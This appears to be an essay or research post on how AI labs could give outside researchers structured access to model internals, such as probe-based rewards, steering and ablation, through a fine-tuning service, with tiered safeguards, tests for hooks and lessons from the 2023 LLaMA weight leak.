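Neel Nanda said that using internals in frontier training would be a "massive pain", and a commenter replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it would take a few days, but they were partly talking about different tasks. The reply followed a question about the simplest case, adding a probe's score to the reward in reinforcement learning, which Nanda agreed would be only "fairly annoying". A lab could run the probe while the model generates text, or on a second pass over the finished text, which is easier to build but uses more compute. Nanda still expected labs to resist because training systems are delicate and failures are expensive. The commenter thought the risk was low because a probe uses hardly any memory or compute.

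We can't tell from either estimate how long a public service would take to build. Steering and ablation change the calculation that produces the gradients, whereas a reward is only a number supplied at the end. A service must also keep each customer's hooks separate and keep working when the lab changes its models. But the lab could build all this into its fine-tuning service without changing the system that trains its next frontier model. Thinking Machines says Tinker offers "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally", and if that's accurate, some labs already have most of the underlying software.

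A few quick tests would catch the most likely errors. A hook with a strength of zero should not change the loss or gradients. After an ablation, the reading along the removed direction should be zero, and so should the gradient in that direction just before the hook. Adding one customer's hook to a shared batch should not change other customers' results, apart from rounding.

The lab would spend more time dealing with people than writing code, at least for sensitive access. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff experienced in running secure outside access, or that those staff may be too busy. They suggest adopting shared standards to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate each project.

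### Matching safeguards to access

A lab doesn't have to offer everyone the same interventions. Hurel and colleagues argue for protections that fit the particular risk instead of blanket restrictions. They start from established security principles, including giving people only the access their work requires, sharing as little data as possible and setting time limits. Charnock and colleagues list specific measures from other industries. The table combines these ideas into one possible arrangement, which is inferred from the two papers and not proposed in either.

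| Users | What they could do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Read and steer along directions the lab provides, during training only | Usage limits, logs of every request, checks on the trained model |
| Vetted outside researchers | Use their own directions, and keep hooks on while the model writes | Personnel screening, temporary accounts, legal agreements, adapters that stay on the server |
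| Researchers working on site | Run their own code and analyse full activations | Supervised rooms, company machines without wireless connections, review of any files that leave |

Tinker already has some of the necessary controls, including role-based permissions and a log that administrators can search with their own software. Legal agreements need more care in research than in ordinary business. A confidentiality clause could protect the model's architecture and still let researchers publish an unfavourable result, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does.

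Remote access also avoids giving users a copy of the weights that they could leak, and no agreement can undo a leak. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. By then, revoking an account would have been useless because anyone could have copied the weights.

Most of this would let researchers run new experiments on a finished model, but the service could also let them repeat part of the lab's own training. In a service like Tinker, they could start from an earlier checkpoint as they would from any other model. The lab could store the training batches on its server and let a researcher request the next thousand steps by name. The researcher would run those steps once with the hook on and once with it off, then compare how the two models behaved without seeing the training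 data.
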